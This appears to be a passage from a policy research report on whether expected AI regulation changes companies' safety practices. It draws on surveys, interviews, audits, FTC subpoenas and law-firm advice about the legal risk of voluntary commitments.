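AI developers' positions on individual bills are harder to establish, partly because much of the bargaining happened before any text was published. For example, the Senate draft in September was not yet public when Reuters reported on it. The report, which Stan summarises, drew on Senate aides and a lobbyist involved in the talks. Senators were then arguing over who would run the safety tests. Banks had gained most from meetings with the Federal Reserve before it published its rules, so AI companies with access to the Senate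 talks may also have had the most influence at this stage.

CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Representative Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act in July, even though the bill then contained a preemption clause. On 19 November Trahan announced that the bill would instead set a floor, letting states keep or pass stronger laws. Developers would then face federal duties and could still face the Illinois audits. Whether a company keeps supporting the bill is now evidence of why it supported it, because the change gives a reason to withdraw only to companies that mainly wanted to escape state laws. Democrats will control the House in January, which makes a return to full preemption less likely and a floor more likely. Developers that had been waiting for Congress to remove their state duties therefore have more reason to start preparing for those duties.

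## Surveys, interviews and experiments with people in companies

Employees who argued for hiring a safety team or postponing a launch often know why their company did so, which is rarely clear from its lobbying and published policies. Researchers have surveyed and interviewed many such employees, but seldom with a focus on the companies that train the most capable models.

### An experiment with managers

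For *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (2024), Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues ran a randomised online experiment with more than a thousand US managers. Four groups each read about a different kind of AI regulation, and the researchers compared their answers with those of a control group. The managers rated how important layoffs, bias, safety, privacy and transparency are when a company adopts AI. They also said in how many business processes they would adopt AI over the next year, and divided a hypothetical AI budget among six uses. The results below come from the same researchers' summary for Brookings, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?*

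| What the group read about | Was the law still to come? | Concern for safety | Planned use of AI | Budget share for AI strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general AI law, like the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act | Yes | Higher | Lower | 2 to 3 points higher |
| The federal agency for the manager's industry | Partly | Higher | Lower | 2 to 3 points higher |
| Existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights | No | Higher | Lower | 2 to 3 points higher |
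| A data privacy law, like California's of 2020 | No | Higher | Lower | No clear change |

On average, the managers gave about 15% of the budget to strategy, which means fitting AI into the company's wider plans. An extra 2 to 3 points increases spending on strategy by about a sixth. In the study by Cuéllar and colleagues, strategy includes ethical issues. But the managers took the extra money mainly from training employees and buying AI software, and they planned to hire more managers but not more technical workers. The budget had no category for safety testing, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have paid for more of it.

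Managers who read only about the negligence rules that already bound them reacted similarly, becoming more concerned about safety and planning to use less AI. The experiment is therefore good evidence that thinking about the law makes managers more cautious, but weaker evidence that the prospect of a new law does.

Stated intentions are also weak evidence of what managers will do, because calling safety very important in a survey doesn't require them to delay a product or take money from a colleague's team. The managers read about regulation and answered the questions in the same survey, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for, and the effect may have faded within days.

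The sample is a poor match for frontier AI developers because most of these managers were deciding whether to use AI, not how to build it. They can reduce legal risk simply by using less AI. Planned use fell more in smaller companies, which have less money for compliance. A frontier developer cannot cut back on AI without giving up its business. The closest equivalent would be to delay or withhold a model, and the experiment does not estimate how often a developer would do that.

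### How a future duty helps safety staff

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on the fairness, privacy, transparency or safety of AI products. It found that these employees often cite existing and expected laws to get money and staff. The prospect of regulation often led companies to write internal policies and create specialist jobs before anyone could enforce a rule.

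*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why employees need this argument. It draws on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former AI ethics staff at technology companies. Product managers controlled the time and money, and senior leaders set launch dates. Ethics staff seldom had the authority to delay a product, so they had to persuade people who would miss a deadline if they agreed. One social scientist said it was hard to argue for specific work because neither the law nor the research was clear. When ethics staff offered engineers tools for measuring fairness, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often no legal standard set one.

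An upcoming law can give a safety team a requirement, a deadline and a penalty to cite. Suppose the team wants six more weeks to test a model. Without a law, it has to convince the product manager that the tests will probably find something serious, which nobody can know before running them. If a law will soon require the tests, the team can ask how the company plans to comply. The company's lawyers then have a reason to support the delay, and they usually have more power than the safety team. Deng and colleagues report that citing a future law works particularly well in companies with established legal and compliance departments.

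For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people from 13 companies between July and September 2023. Nearly all mentioned legal compliance as a reason to do responsible AI work. In an example of anticipatory compliance, an employee of a large financial company said the company already followed much stricter rules than the law required because the law might change. An employee of a large entertainment company described voluntary work as a way to forestall regulation, since lawmakers would probably impose requirements that were harder to meet if companies did nothing.

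One interviewee at an electronics company said the threat of liability worked because the sums were in the billions. The fines under SB 53 are far smaller and unlikely to sway a product manager with a major launch to protect. A safety team at a frontier developer would probably have to emphasise the public embarrassment of an investigation instead.

Citing regulation to argue for responsible AI work also often fails. Deng and colleagues cite eleven studies when discussing this argument, but more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Most of the evidence that the argument works comes from the people who make it. Wang and colleagues recruited through personal networks, social media and referrals, and asked about past successes. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined, some because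 they had signed non-disclosure agreements. The interviews therefore show that some employees use the argument, but not how much money it brings in.

Fear of bad publicity could also explain why companies change what they do before a law binds. Every person Wang and colleagues interviewed said that fear of bad press motivated their company, and several kept lists of other companies' failures to show to colleagues. Deng and colleagues found that specialist jobs and formal procedures became more common in studies published from 2023 onwards. The EU was then completing its AI Act, but chatbots had also just made AI everyday news. Employees who cite both a coming law and a recent scandal may not know which one persuaded their managers.

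Spending on compliance may also change little. In studies of finance, healthcare and human resources, Deng and colleagues found that companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave anyone the support or expertise to do it. They compare this with how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law, by setting up procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good faith even if the underlying practices stayed the same.

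### What companies do with the warning

A deadline can have a similar effect without a law. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024) describes how the drug company AstraZeneca prepared for a voluntary audit of its use of AI. The approaching audit led managers to discuss the company's ethics principles with their teams, and gave business areas a reason to develop procedures for showing that they followed those principles. This suggests that a date and an examiner matter as much as the legal duty. If so, the Illinois audit requirement may change a developer's internal practices more than a requirement to publish a document would.

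Demand for AI audits also seems to have grown before laws required them. Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024), in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, interviewed 34 people involved in such audits in seven countries. They report that the field grew rapidly because companies and auditors expected regulation. People who sell audits have a reason to tell clients that a law is coming, but clients who buy audits before a law requires them are still preparing for it.

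*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) followed three actions that a company took within eight weeks of an internal workshop on compliance. The logging requirement matched what developers already wanted. The requirement to tell users that they were dealing with AI mostly meant documenting what the company already did. Technical documentation was an extra burden that developers had little reason to take on apart from regulation, so it is the best sign of the three that regulation changed what people did. The researchers chose these actions to illustrate different situations, so the study does not show how common each situation is.

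Companies can do little to prepare for a law even when their staff consider it highly relevant. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) reports a survey about the EU AI Act with 15 responses. Most participants considered the act highly relevant, but only one organisation had fully implemented and monitored its internal requirements. 40% were experimenting or adapting their processes, and 27% were monitoring developments. Nearly half spent less than ten hours a month on such legal obligations. The sample is small, so these percentages are only a rough guide, and some respondents may have had few duties under the act.

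### Evidence from frontier developers

Deng and colleagues recommend that future research examine OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, because their speed and the high stakes may affect how they make decisions. Most of the studies in the review concern older kinds of AI. Some of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed may have worked for a company that now trains frontier models, but the researchers changed the companies' names. Those interviews dealt with ethics in product development, not with testing models for loss of control or the ability to help someone make biological weapons.

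The most useful testimony from a frontier developer would connect a specific rule to a specific decision, such as a former employee recalling that the company hired an outside evaluator because of a certain bill. Official explanations, such as Anthropic's for dropping its promise to pause, are less reliable because companies have reputations to protect. Staff accounts have their own bias, since former employees may have left after losing an argument about safety.

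Filings with securities regulators are another source, because companies can face lawsuits for misleading investors. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock market listing, warned that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. The company also said that an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

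That is an unusually direct link between government action and a model's design, but it describes a possibility, not a plan. Companies also have a reason to list every serious risk they can think of, since investors may sue over one they left out. The FTC is using powers it already has, so the warning concerns enforcement of existing law and does not show that an announced rule has changed Anthropic's spending, testing or releases.

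### Legal risk as a reason to promise less

Expected regulation can also discourage voluntary work. An employee of another large financial company told Wang and colleagues that going beyond current law was risky because the extra work might conflict with a later rule. The employee of the entertainment company said that people were unsure whether the work might itself create legal risk, since a lawsuit could force the company to hand over embarrassing findings. Someone at a social media company said it did responsible AI work but avoided making it visible, for fear of criticism.

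WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), an alert that the law firm sent to clients on 17 November, advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. It also advises them to check that any commitments are consistent with state and local law and with what they are telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The firm expects the new Democratic majorities in Congress to look more closely at how AI companies test models before release and monitor them afterwards. Because the firm handles investigations, it gains from telling clients to prepare for them, but it also needs clients to find its advice credible.

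The FTC's recent actions make the advice look reasonable. In October 2026 the agency subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). According to Curi, each demand was 50 pages long and covered documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency can investigate deceptive practices, including claims that mislead users, so a company that advertised a safeguard it did not use could face an investigation even if no AI law required the safeguard.

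This shows that regulators are asking about safety practices, but not yet that they are enforcing voluntary promises. The FTC may be interested mainly in the incidents themselves. Still, a cautious lawyer could advise a client to promise less without waiting for a ruling.

The fear that early work could conflict with a later rule also has some basis. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy and state laws. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) explains the agency's theory that a company could deceive users if it changed its AI's output to comply with state law, the output differed from what users expected, and the company did not adequately tell them. Under this theory, intending to comply with state law would be no defence. The law firm warns that companies could face significant uncertainty in reconciling state and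 federal duties with their own responsible AI commitments. The proposal covers uses such as hiring and lending, so it is less likely to discourage tests for catastrophic risks.

A company that fears what tests might reveal has a reason to run fewer of them. This is more dangerous than fear of legal trouble over a promise, which may only make the company's framework vaguer. Lawmakers can reduce the danger by making the tests compulsory, because a developer then also takes a legal risk by skipping them.
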